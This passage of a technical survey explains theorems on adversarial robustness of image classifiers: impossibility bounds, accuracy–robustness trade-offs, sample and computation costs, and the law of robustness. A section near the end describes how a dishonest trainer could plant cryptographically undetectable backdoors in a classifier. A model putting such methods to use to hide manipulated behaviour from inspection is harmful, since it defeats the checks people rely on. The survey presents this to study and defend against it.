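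Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues found that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, but one tool did so 955 times because of a last-minute programming error. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties of the small vision transformers, while the winner could prove only 123. No other tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. In the longer term, the organisers aim to require every tool to output its proofs in a form that a separate program can check.

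## Theorems on whether a robust classifier can exist

Whereas a certificate covers one network at one image, several theorems from 2018 cover every possible classifier. They prove that for certain kinds of data, most inputs lie close to an adversarial example. The theorems assume that each class is spread widely over the space of possible images. If real photographs met this assumption, a complete defence would be impossible, but they seem far from meeting it.

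### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Suppose an attacker changes an input x into x′. Let h be the classifier's answer and c the true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that researchers were using three different definitions of a successful attack:

- **Changed prediction:** h(x′) ≠ h(x), so the classifier's answer has changed.
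- **Corrupted instance:** h(x′) ≠ c(x), so the answer differs from the true class of the original input.
- **Error region:** h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so the answer is wrong for the altered input.

The definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and the change is too small to alter the true class. Otherwise they can conflict. Suppose an attack changes a picture of a horse so much that its true class becomes "dog". A classifier that now answers "dog" fails under the first two definitions but is correct under the third, while one that still answers "horse" fails only under the third. Benchmarks such as RobustBench use the corrupted-instance definition.

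Diochnos and colleagues showed how much the definitions can differ by studying yes-or-no rules on strings of random bits. For example, suppose the true answer is "yes" when five particular bits are all 1, and the classifier answers "yes" only when those five and 95 others are all 1. The classifier is right about 97% of the time, because "no" is nearly always correct. Changing its answer takes about 50 bit flips, so it looks very robust under the changed-prediction definition. But two or three flips are usually enough to make the true answer "yes" while the classifier still answers "no".

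The definition also determines what a theorem can prove. Under the error-region definition, a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples, so a theorem can only show that a classifier with some errors has an adversarial example near most inputs. Theorems that use the other two definitions can also apply to perfect classifiers, but they may count as adversarial some changes that alter an input's true class.

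### Concentration of measure

If you toss a fair coin 10,000 times, the number of heads will almost always be between 4,850 and 5,150, because its standard deviation is only 50. Each possible series of tosses can be treated as a point, with the distance between two series defined as the number of tosses on which they differ. About half of all series have 5,000 heads or fewer. Nearly all the rest have at most 5,150, so changing 150 or fewer heads to tails would move any of them into the first half. That distance is short compared with the roughly 5,000 tosses on which two random series differ.

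This is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that fills half of the space. The proofs use isoperimetric inequalities, which identify the sets that grow most slowly when one adds every point within a given distance. For coin tosses, these are sets like the one above, defined by a limit on the number of heads.

An attacker who can make slightly larger changes can also defeat a classifier that has far fewer errors. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of all series of coin tosses. Its errors are hardest to reach if they are all at one extreme, such as the series with the fewest heads, but even then the nearest errors are only 2.33 standard deviations from the average number of heads. Diochnos and colleagues proved that for inputs of n random bits, flipping about 1.17√n bits is enough to raise any classifier's error rate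 from 1% to 50%, and flipping 2.34√n is enough to raise it to 99%. For 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips.

These results use the error-region definition and assume that every string of bits is equally likely, which Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge does not describe images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general theorem that Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody also published in 2018. It covers every imperfect classifier and any data that concentrates strongly enough, but it does not establish whether real images do.

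### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, looked for the same effect in trained networks. Their data are points in 500 dimensions, half on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. Comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15 always gives the right answer, and moving the point by less than 0.15 can't change that answer.

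They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that returns the point to its original sphere after every step, so its true class cannot change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

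Their theorem explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in ten million, it gives only 0.23. Doubling the measured distance of 0.18 would require an error rate below one in 10¹⁵.

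Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks, using three designs and five training set sizes. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. The networks could therefore become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

The bound no longer applies if a network makes no errors. They showed this with a simpler network that squares the input to each hidden unit. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and the network is perfect if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. All 500 were in this range when they trained it on an unlimited supply of new points, but 325 were outside it when they used only one million points. The network trained on one million points still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the effects of the bad coefficients cancel out on a typical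 point. They estimated its error rate at about 10⁻²⁰.

Even when training started from a perfect solution, the worst-case loss rose as the average loss fell, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to solve the problem without a neural network. The method compares the distances between points, which are typically larger on the outer sphere, and gives a nearly perfect robust classifier.

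The results for spheres may be of limited relevance to images, because a sphere extends equally in every direction while MNIST digits vary mostly along a few. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that contained 1% of MNIST digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The geometry of MNIST therefore seems to allow about five times more robustness without a lower error rate.

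### Images spread over a cube

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers perfect classifiers too, because it uses the corrupted-instance definition. They treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. Each class has a probability density over the cube, and U is the highest value that density reaches. Take any classifier that assigns a given class to no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is then either misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with probability at least

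1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The original paper has −2πε² in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identified as a typing error.)

The proof starts with the part of the cube that the classifier assigns to other classes, which fills at least half of it. By concentration of measure, all but a small fraction of the cube, at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), lies within ε of that part. Only images in the remaining region are safe. The class's density never exceeds U, so the probability of drawing a safe image is at most U times the region's volume.

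With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability of an error or an adversarial example is at least 1 − exp(−π)/(2π), or about 0.993. On CIFAR-10, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 moves each pixel value by only about 4.6/255 if the attacker spreads it evenly.

However, a class with U = 1 is spread evenly over the whole cube. Its images look like television static, and it overlaps every other class, so no classifier could identify it reliably even without an attack. With U = 2, two classes can each fill one half of the cube, in which case a perfect classifier exists. The bound is still 0.986, but any change that alters this classifier's output moves the image into the other class's half, so its true class changes too. The classifier therefore has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition.

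### How a high density makes the bound empty

For ε = 1, the bound falls to zero once U reaches about 145, and real classes could easily exceed that. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image stays within a fixed range that covers 99.8% of the scale. The class then fits into 0.998³⁰⁷², or about 0.2%, of the cube's volume, so its density must reach at least 469 somewhere. The formula then gives 1 − 469 × 0.0069, or about −2.2, which guarantees nothing because every probability is at least zero.

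A larger ε can make the bound positive again, but the changes to the input soon become too large to count as adversarial. If each value stays within a range half as wide as the full scale, the bound becomes positive only when the attacker can change every value by about 120/255.

The theorem is even weaker under the ℓ∞ norm. At 8/255, the formula is negative even for U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues also give a tighter version. If two classes each fill half the cube, it guarantees that about 6% of images are vulnerable. This guarantee can't be improved much, because a classifier that only checks whether an image's first value is above ½ is vulnerable only when that value is within 8/255 of ½, which is also about 6% of the time. So even for data that looks like static, the theorem allows robust accuracy of up to about 94% in this two-class case.

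### Images from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a more realistic assumption, that images come from a generative model. The model takes d random numbers from a normal distribution and turns them into a picture. If its Lipschitz constant is L and no class contains more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier, the share of pictures whose predicted class changes within a distance η is at least

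1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η² / (2L²))

For η = 2L, this share is 83%. If the pictures are scaled to a typical length of √d and the generator is smooth enough that L = 1, a distance of 2L is 20% of a picture's length when d is 100, but only 2% when d is 10,000. The generator can also produce the altered picture, so it should look natural. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that two accurate classifiers must share many of these perturbations, which offers another explanation for transfer attacks.

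For CIFAR-10, they trained a generator with d = 100. The theorem implied that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of an image's typical length would alter the prediction. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding change was 0.2% of the typical length. The theorem therefore allows a classifier about 50 times more robust than that network.

The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

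| Theorem | Data | Definition | Covers perfect classifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diochnos and colleagues | Random bits | Error region | No |
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points on a sphere | Error region | No |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any data that concentrates strongly | Error region | No |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Classes with limited density in a cube | Corrupted instance | Yes |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Output of a smooth generator | Changed prediction | Yes |

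### Classes that occupy small, separate regions

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what data would have to look like for a robust classifier to exist. Their first condition is that at least one class must be localised, meaning that nearly all of its images lie in a tiny part of the space. (They call this concentration, but it is almost the opposite of the concentration of measure described above.)

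A robustly classified image must lie at least ε inside the region the classifier assigns to its class. A thin layer at the edge of a high-dimensional region contains almost all of its volume. For a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, removing an outer layer 0.01 thick leaves 0.99³⁰⁷² of the volume, or about 4 parts in 10¹⁴. If the classifier is robust on nearly all images of a class, those images must fit into the part of the region left after removing a layer ε thick.

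Localisation alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same tiny region. Pal and colleagues therefore added a second condition, that each class's region must hardly overlap with the other classes' regions even after those are expanded by 2ε. They proved that a robust classifier exists when both conditions hold. This classifier gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region, with some adjustment where these areas overlap.

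They also constructed an example for which Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for data on a sphere guarantees nothing. The first class lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its density grows without limit near P, which makes U infinite. The second class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. A flat boundary between the classes is robust. With ε = 0.01, an attacker can fool it on about 10% of the first class and, in high dimensions, almost none of the second.

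The two sets of theorems make opposite assumptions about the data, so they don't contradict each other. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists but give no general method for finding it, which can be much harder (see the next section).

### Measuring the distance between real classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in standard image datasets. If every image is more than 2ε from every image of a different class, a classifier that gives each input the label of its nearest dataset image will still label an image correctly after any change of size up to ε, because the altered image is at most ε from its original and more than ε from any image of another class. They found that the classes were generally much further apart than 2ε for the usual values of ε, and concluded that accuracy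 and robustness need not conflict on these datasets.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve under attack when classes come close together. If a cat image and a dog image are close enough that an attacker can turn either into the same picture, the classifier has to give that picture one label, so it must fail on at least one of the two originals. They used optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as efficiently as possible, to find the largest number of such pairs that share no images. If 100 cats and 100 dogs contain 30 of these pairs, every classifier gets at least 30 of the 200 images wrong under attack, an error rate of at least 15%.

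If all the images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, there are no such pairs and the bound is zero. The distances between classes in these datasets therefore don't rule out robustness at the usual ε. But a dataset is only a sample of the possible images. A larger sample could contain closer pairs, and a classifier that compares images with stored ones may still misclassify new photographs. So the measurements don't show that a robust classifier exists for all photographs.

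### What happens as resolution rises

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the theorems' assumptions on the same images at several resolutions. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (VegSeed) and food (Food-30), as well as AI-generated pictures (ResynthDB). For ResynthDB, the classifier had to identify which generator made each picture.

To measure localisation, they fitted a box around each class, aligned with the directions in which its images varied most. They wrote the box's volume as exp(−λn), so a higher λ means a more localised class. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 for 32×32 images to 2.91 for 96×96 images, which means the typical side of the box shrank from 45% of a pixel value's range to about 5%. The other two datasets showed the same trend. With λ this high, Shafahi and colleagues' bound is vacuous for any change small enough to matter.

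These estimates probably exaggerate the localisation. A 96-pixel image has 27,648 values, but VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers had to make about 100 altered copies of each. With barely more images than dimensions, a fitted box tends to be too thin in some directions, which gets worse as resolution rises. Most of the localisation also reflects what all the photographs have in common and doesn't separate one class from another, since λ was 2.31 for the whole VegSeed dataset at 96 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not test separation, which they consider generally intractable to measure for real image distributions.

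They then trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four resolutions and four types of training or defence, and measured the smallest changes that fooled them. The table shows the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The figures are converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
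|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

At higher resolutions, the change per value fell sharply, so attacks became harder to see. The total ℓ2 length of the change rose because the larger images have 39 times as many values, but it rose much less than it would have if the change per value had stayed the same. Attacks that make the network output a particular wrong class also needed less distortion relative to untargeted ones. On VegSeed, they required 3.8 times the mean squared error of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400.

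So attacks became easier even though the classes looked more localised. If the theorems explained the vulnerability, one would expect attacks to become harder. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks.

An argument by Shafahi and colleagues suggests that the lower robustness at 256×256 pixels is largely due to the networks. They proved that enlarging MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels leaves the best possible robustness per pixel unchanged. Part of the proof also applies to real photographs. A classifier can shrink a 256×256 image to 64×64 by averaging each 4×4 block of pixels, then pass it to a network trained at that size. Averaging never increases the typical change per value, so the attacker gains nothing from the higher resolution. This classifier would be about as robust per value as the 64×64 network,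 although losing fine detail might reduce its clean accuracy. The networks trained at 256×256 were much less robust than that, so training must have missed a more robust solution.

Shafahi and colleagues also found that dimension alone does not determine how vulnerable a network is. MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 values, about as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater variety of images within each CIFAR-10 class. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that high-dimensional geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

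### Human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist

People recognise objects in photographs despite small changes to the pixels. Pal and colleagues treat this as evidence that a robust classifier for natural images exists. If one does, their theorem implies that natural images must be localised. Fawzi and colleagues similarly conclude from their own theorem that, if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very large number of random inputs, because such images would have small perturbations that fool people too.

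The argument is persuasive, but nobody has tested people as thoroughly as networks. The people who outperformed the best CIFAR-10 network were tested on images designed to fool that network, and nobody can compute the gradients needed to attack a particular person's visual system.

Using human vision as evidence also risks circularity, because people supply the labels. If the true class of a picture is whatever people see in it, human judgement has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition, even if small changes easily alter what people see. Human vision is useful evidence only under the other two definitions, where we can measure how often people change their answers. Even then, it would show only that some system can be robust, not that a network of practical size could learn to be.

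## Theorems on what a robust classifier costs in data, size and computation

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier for photographs exists, but people may still be unable to build one. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes too much computation even with enough data, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. Several theorems now address how much data and computation robustness requires and how large the network must be, mostly for data much simpler than photographs. Others address whether robustness must reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

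### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed data on which a classifier must give up some accuracy to be robust. The two classes are labelled +1 and −1. One input value equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other d values follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean μ times the label, where μ is tiny.

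Suppose d = 10,000 and μ = 0.03. Each weak value has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every value by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. This attacker can't reverse the sign of the reliable value, so a classifier that uses only that value is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

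No classifier can have both advantages. Suppose one is right on 99% of unaltered inputs. The reliable value is wrong on 5% of inputs and the classifier is wrong on at most 1%, so when the reliable value is wrong, the classifier must follow the weak values at least 80% of the time. The attack creates the same conflict in the 95% of inputs where the reliable value is right, by making the weak values look exactly as they would in the other class. The classifier again follows the weak values at least 80% of the time, and now it is wrong. On the remaining 5% of inputs, the attack makes all the evidence point to the wrong class. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. In general, if the reliable value is right with probability p and the classifier errs on a share δ of clean inputs, its robust accuracy is at most δ · p/(1 − p). With p = 95% and a clean accuracy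 of 96%, this limit is 76%.

More data would not remove the trade-off in this example, because even someone who knows the exact distribution faces it. Papernot and colleagues had earlier stated a trade-off for models that learn from limited data.

Photo classifiers face this trade-off between accuracy and robustness only if the fragile patterns in photographs contain information that no robust pattern has. They need no trade-off if the classes are well separated, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found them to be in standard datasets. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated, because their normal distributions have no outer limit and so overlap.

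Yang and colleagues therefore blamed the loss of accuracy in real networks on training methods that generalise badly. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised one TRADES network's CIFAR-10 accuracy under ten-step PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% without reducing its clean accuracy. It didn't help plain adversarial training. The gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary networks has also shrunk, which suggests that most of the loss was avoidable.

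For data whose classes blend into each other, some trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack seems unavoidable in the worst case. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) splits a classifier's excess error under attack into its ordinary excess error and a term for how susceptible its decision boundary is. Reducing the second term can increase the first, and the paper gives an explicit curve of the best achievable combinations. For some attack sizes, a classifier with the best possible ordinary error rate must be suboptimal under attack.

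### How many more examples robust learning needs

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two classes that form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, which they made just compact enough for a single labelled example to give a classifier with at most 1% error. To get the same error rate under ℓ∞ changes of size ε to the input, a learner needs ε²√d examples, up to constants. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing under such changes.

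A simple classification problem illustrates why robustness takes extra examples. Each input has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10. Each value has a mean of either +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite mean in the other, with noise of standard deviation 4.5. A learner with one example from the first class can use that example's values as the weights of a linear classifier. This classifier gives new inputs from that class an average score of about 3,072 and is right more than 99% of the time.

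But those weights are mostly noise. Their average size is about 3.7, although the signal has size 1, and the attacker benefits from every weight whether or not it carries signal. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by 0.25 × 3.7 × 3,072, or about 2,800, and accuracy falls to about 58%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the score by only about 1,500, and accuracy under attack is above 99%. This agrees with the formula, since ε²√d is 3.5 here.

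Robustness therefore requires more data, but the increase is moderate, since √d is only 388 even for a photograph with 150,528 values. The increase also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues' second model uses inputs made of +1s and −1s, each of which matches its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, about √d of them at the largest ε the theorem covers, ignoring logarithmic factors. But a classifier that first rounds every value back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs only one example. MNIST resembles this model, which helps explain why rounding its pixels protects it so well. CIFAR-10 is probably closer to the Gaussian model, and extra training images have produced most of the gains in robust accuracy there.

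Bubeck and colleagues proved that data is unlikely to be the main obstacle if a robust classifier exists. If the learner has a list of candidate classifiers, one of which is robust, each bad candidate fails on a random example with some fixed probability. A moderate number of examples therefore rules out nearly all the bad candidates, and doubling the length of the list adds only a constant number to the examples needed. For Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian data, there are essentially 2ᵈ candidates, so the number of examples needed is proportional to d. A similar bound holds for images from a generative model of reasonable size. However, the learner has to check every candidate on the list.

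### Robust learning without assumptions about the data

PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory studies how many examples are enough to learn a good classifier, whatever the data look like, provided that some classifier in a given family does well. The number depends on the family's VC dimension v, the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have v = 3, because they can split some sets of three points in all eight ways but no set of four points in all sixteen. If some member of the family makes no errors, ordinary learning needs about v/η examples to reach an error rate of η. Choosing a member that fits the examples requires at most a logarithmic factor more.

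In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that choosing a member of a family of classifiers can fail under attack. In the simplest version of their construction, every member classifies a set of widely spaced points correctly. But each member misclassifies altered inputs near some of those points, and no two members misclassify the same altered input. This family has a VC dimension of only 1. The training examples reveal which members misclassify altered inputs near the training points, but the learner may still choose a member that does so near many of the other points. With a suitable family of this kind, no amount of data prevents this.

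A majority vote of any three members is robust near these points, because no two members share a flaw. Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner allowed to combine classifiers in this way can robustly learn any family with a finite VC dimension v, against any perturbation set. But their bound on the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with v.

Two papers from 2026 independently showed that exponentially many examples are not needed. Montasser's *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* and Hanneke and Shaeiri's *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* showed that about v/η examples are enough when some member of the family is perfectly robust. Up to a constant factor, this is the same as for ordinary learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri also matched the ordinary rate when no member is perfectly robust.

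Their method keeps each training example with probability one half, runs robust training on those kept, repeats this for many random selections, and has the resulting classifiers vote. If the vote is wrong at an altered version of an example that none of the voters trained on, at least half of the voters must be wrong there, while every classifier that did train on the example is right there. An error there therefore shows that a classifier didn't train on that example. A family with a small VC dimension can't produce enough different patterns of errors for the vote to be wrong in this way often, and Hanneke and Shaeiri proved that it can happen for at most 60v examples, however large the training set.

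This doesn't contradict the Gaussian result, because PAC bounds describe the worst possible data. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so in the worst case ordinary and robust learning both need examples in proportion to d. In the Gaussian model both need fewer, with one example enough for ordinary learning and about √d needed for robust learning.

The guarantee is also far from covering a real image classifier. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the limit of 60v failures is informative only if v is at most 833, but a network that can memorise arbitrary labels for the whole training set has a v of at least 50,000. The proofs also assume that robust training finds the best possible fit under every allowed perturbation, which PGD only approximates. The vote can also take a lot of computation. Montasser proved that for some families, a learner that relies on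 robust training has to run that training at least 2ᵛ⁺¹ − 1 times, however many examples it has, though for linear classifiers a number proportional to v is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether votes among adversarially trained networks would reduce overfitting in practice.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a minimum size for networks that fit their training data smoothly. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of values in each, p the number of parameters, and L the network's Lipschitz constant. If the network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow, then with high probability

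L ≥ √(nd/p)

up to constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for how close the fit is. A network with about n parameters can fit the data, but it takes about n · d to fit them with a small Lipschitz constant.

The proof starts with a single function. If the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all of them, so it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. If the labels are random, the probability that a given function fits all n of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L².

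For CIFAR-10, n · d is 50,000 × 3,072, so the threshold is about 154 million parameters. A network with a hundredth of that would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, again ignoring constants, so a given gap between its logits would certify only a tenth of the radius. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling study had between 6 million and 316 million parameters, so the largest were above the threshold.

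Using all 3,072 dimensions probably overstates the requirement, because photographs don't vary freely in every direction. Bubeck and Sellke suggest using a smaller "effective dimension". With a value between 15 and 150 for MNIST, they get one to ten million parameters, while Mądry and colleagues' MNIST networks became robust at between 0.2 and 3 million. For ImageNet, they speculate that robust networks might need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with at most a billion in the robust networks of 2021. But they also cite an estimate of only about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension. Multiplied by their figure of 14 million images, this gives 560 million parameters, which existing networks have already reached. So we can't tell from the law whether today's ImageNet networks are too small.

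The lower bound also needs three assumptions, and image classifiers may not satisfy them:

- The parameters have a reasonable size, and small changes to them change the output only slightly. This is plausible for trained networks.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits some of it. A developer can avoid this by stopping training early, which is already standard in adversarial training.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or are a mixture of groups that each do. Nobody has established this for photographs.

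Isoperimetry matters mainly for the factor of d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped this assumption, but for arbitrary bounded data the bound shrinks to about √(n/p), which allows a network with only about n parameters to fit the data smoothly. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, allowed data with heavier tails than isoperimetry permits. The original bound still holds for small networks, but it weakens for large ones and rules out smooth fits only below about n√d parameters. For CIFAR-10, that threshold is 2.8 million parameters instead of 154 million.

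Where the assumptions hold, a smooth fit requires n · d parameters, but having that many does not guarantee a robust classifier. The law concerns the fit to the training set, not robust accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits every label. It stores all the training images and labels, outputs the stored label at each image, and fades to zero a short distance away. For typical high-dimensional data, almost every new input is too far from the stored images to get a useful answer.

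Training may also fail to find a smooth fit even when the network is large enough for one. Peter cites work from 2023 on two simplified kinds of network. One became smooth enough once it had about n · d parameters, but the other, which trains only its last layer over random features, remained sensitive at every size. Large networks trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 likewise have no robustness.

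Even the necessity result applies to smoothness, not strictly to robustness. The Lipschitz constant measures the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, so a network could exceed the limit only in places that no attacker can reach from a real photograph.

### Tasks built to be computationally hard

A learner with enough data and a large enough network still has to find the right weights. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a robust classifier exists and a moderate number of examples is enough to determine it, but finding it is computationally infeasible for a very broad class of algorithms.

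The two classes have almost the same Gaussian distribution except within a small, randomly chosen subspace. There, the classes are far apart, but their averages, variances and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. Anyone who knows the subspace can classify the inputs robustly, even under large perturbations. A learner who doesn't know it has almost no information for finding it, because a projection of the data in nearly any other direction looks the same for both classes. It is still easy to find a linear classifier that is accurate but not robust.

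The proof covers algorithms that learn from averages over the data, including stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train networks. Any such algorithm must request a number of averages that grows exponentially with d, even if it gets each one with exponentially high precision. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) then extended the result to all efficient algorithms, assuming that a standard kind of cryptography is secure. In that paper's task, the robust classifier tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs.

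These theorems show that computation can be the only obstacle to robustness, but not that it is the obstacle for photographs. Both tasks were designed to hide the robust pattern, and nothing suggests that robust patterns in photographs, such as the shape of a cat's ears, are hidden like a secret key. Adversarial training also makes steady progress on real images, which would be surprising if their robust patterns were hidden this well.

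### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptography also limits how well anyone can check a finished classifier. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change the network's answer on any input by altering the input slightly, but no efficient algorithm without the key can tell the network from an honestly trained one.

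Their most general construction works on any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce. The company adds a component that treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. An ordinary image almost never contains a valid signature, and finding an input that does would mean forging one. So even someone who can read every weight can't find an input on which the altered network differs from the original, although they might notice the extra component.

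The other construction also hides the backdoor from inspection, but only in certain simple networks. One of these computes many cosines with random frequencies, and only the weights that combine them are trained. The company runs the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It draws the frequencies from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every cosine and therefore the classifier's answer. Distinguishing these frequencies from ordinary random ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that modern encryption relies on. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

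Suppose that someone invents a training method that always produces a perfectly robust network. If it's possible to plant an undetectable backdoor in that method, some networks will have an adversarial example near every input and yet pass every efficient test that the robust ones pass. Certificates would still be sound, because a valid proof of robustness rules out a backdoor within the certified radius. But an efficient verifier would have to fail on the robust networks too, since certifying them would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. A developer who wants a certificate must therefore produce a network with more structure than such a method guarantees, as certified training already does.

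The backdoors that are hidden from full inspection apply only to networks with random, untrained first layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether they would survive ordinary training. The threat also requires a dishonest developer, so developers who control the whole training process, including the random numbers, don't face it.

The signature construction also shows that a complete defence in the cryptographic sense is possible in principle. If the original network were perfectly robust, the altered one would have adversarial examples everywhere, but a white-box attacker without the key could not feasibly find any. Goldwasser and colleagues note that other researchers had already used signatures to build artificial classifiers whose robustness depends on the attacker's limited computing power. Nobody has found a way to give ordinary image classifiers this property, and the attacks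 on published defences took only minutes to compute.

### Algorithms that guarantee robustness

For some kinds of data, finding a robust classifier takes hardly more computation than finding an ordinary one. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan proved this in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (November 2026) for two classes and inputs that follow a standard Gaussian distribution. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose error is within η of the lowest achieved by any classifier for which an input lies within Euclidean distance r of the decision boundary with probability at most K · r. For the classifier it finds, that probability is at most a constant times K · r.

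The algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels while limiting how much it varies around each input. Computing a polynomial's exact maximum and minimum in a ball of radius r is NP-hard in general, so Lange and colleagues add a variable for the distance from the input and require the polynomial to rise at least as fast with this variable as in any input direction. The polynomial's values at r and −r then give upper and lower bounds on what an attacker can achieve, and training can penalise the difference between them. This is a form of adversarial training in which a bound replaces the attack, much as in certified training.

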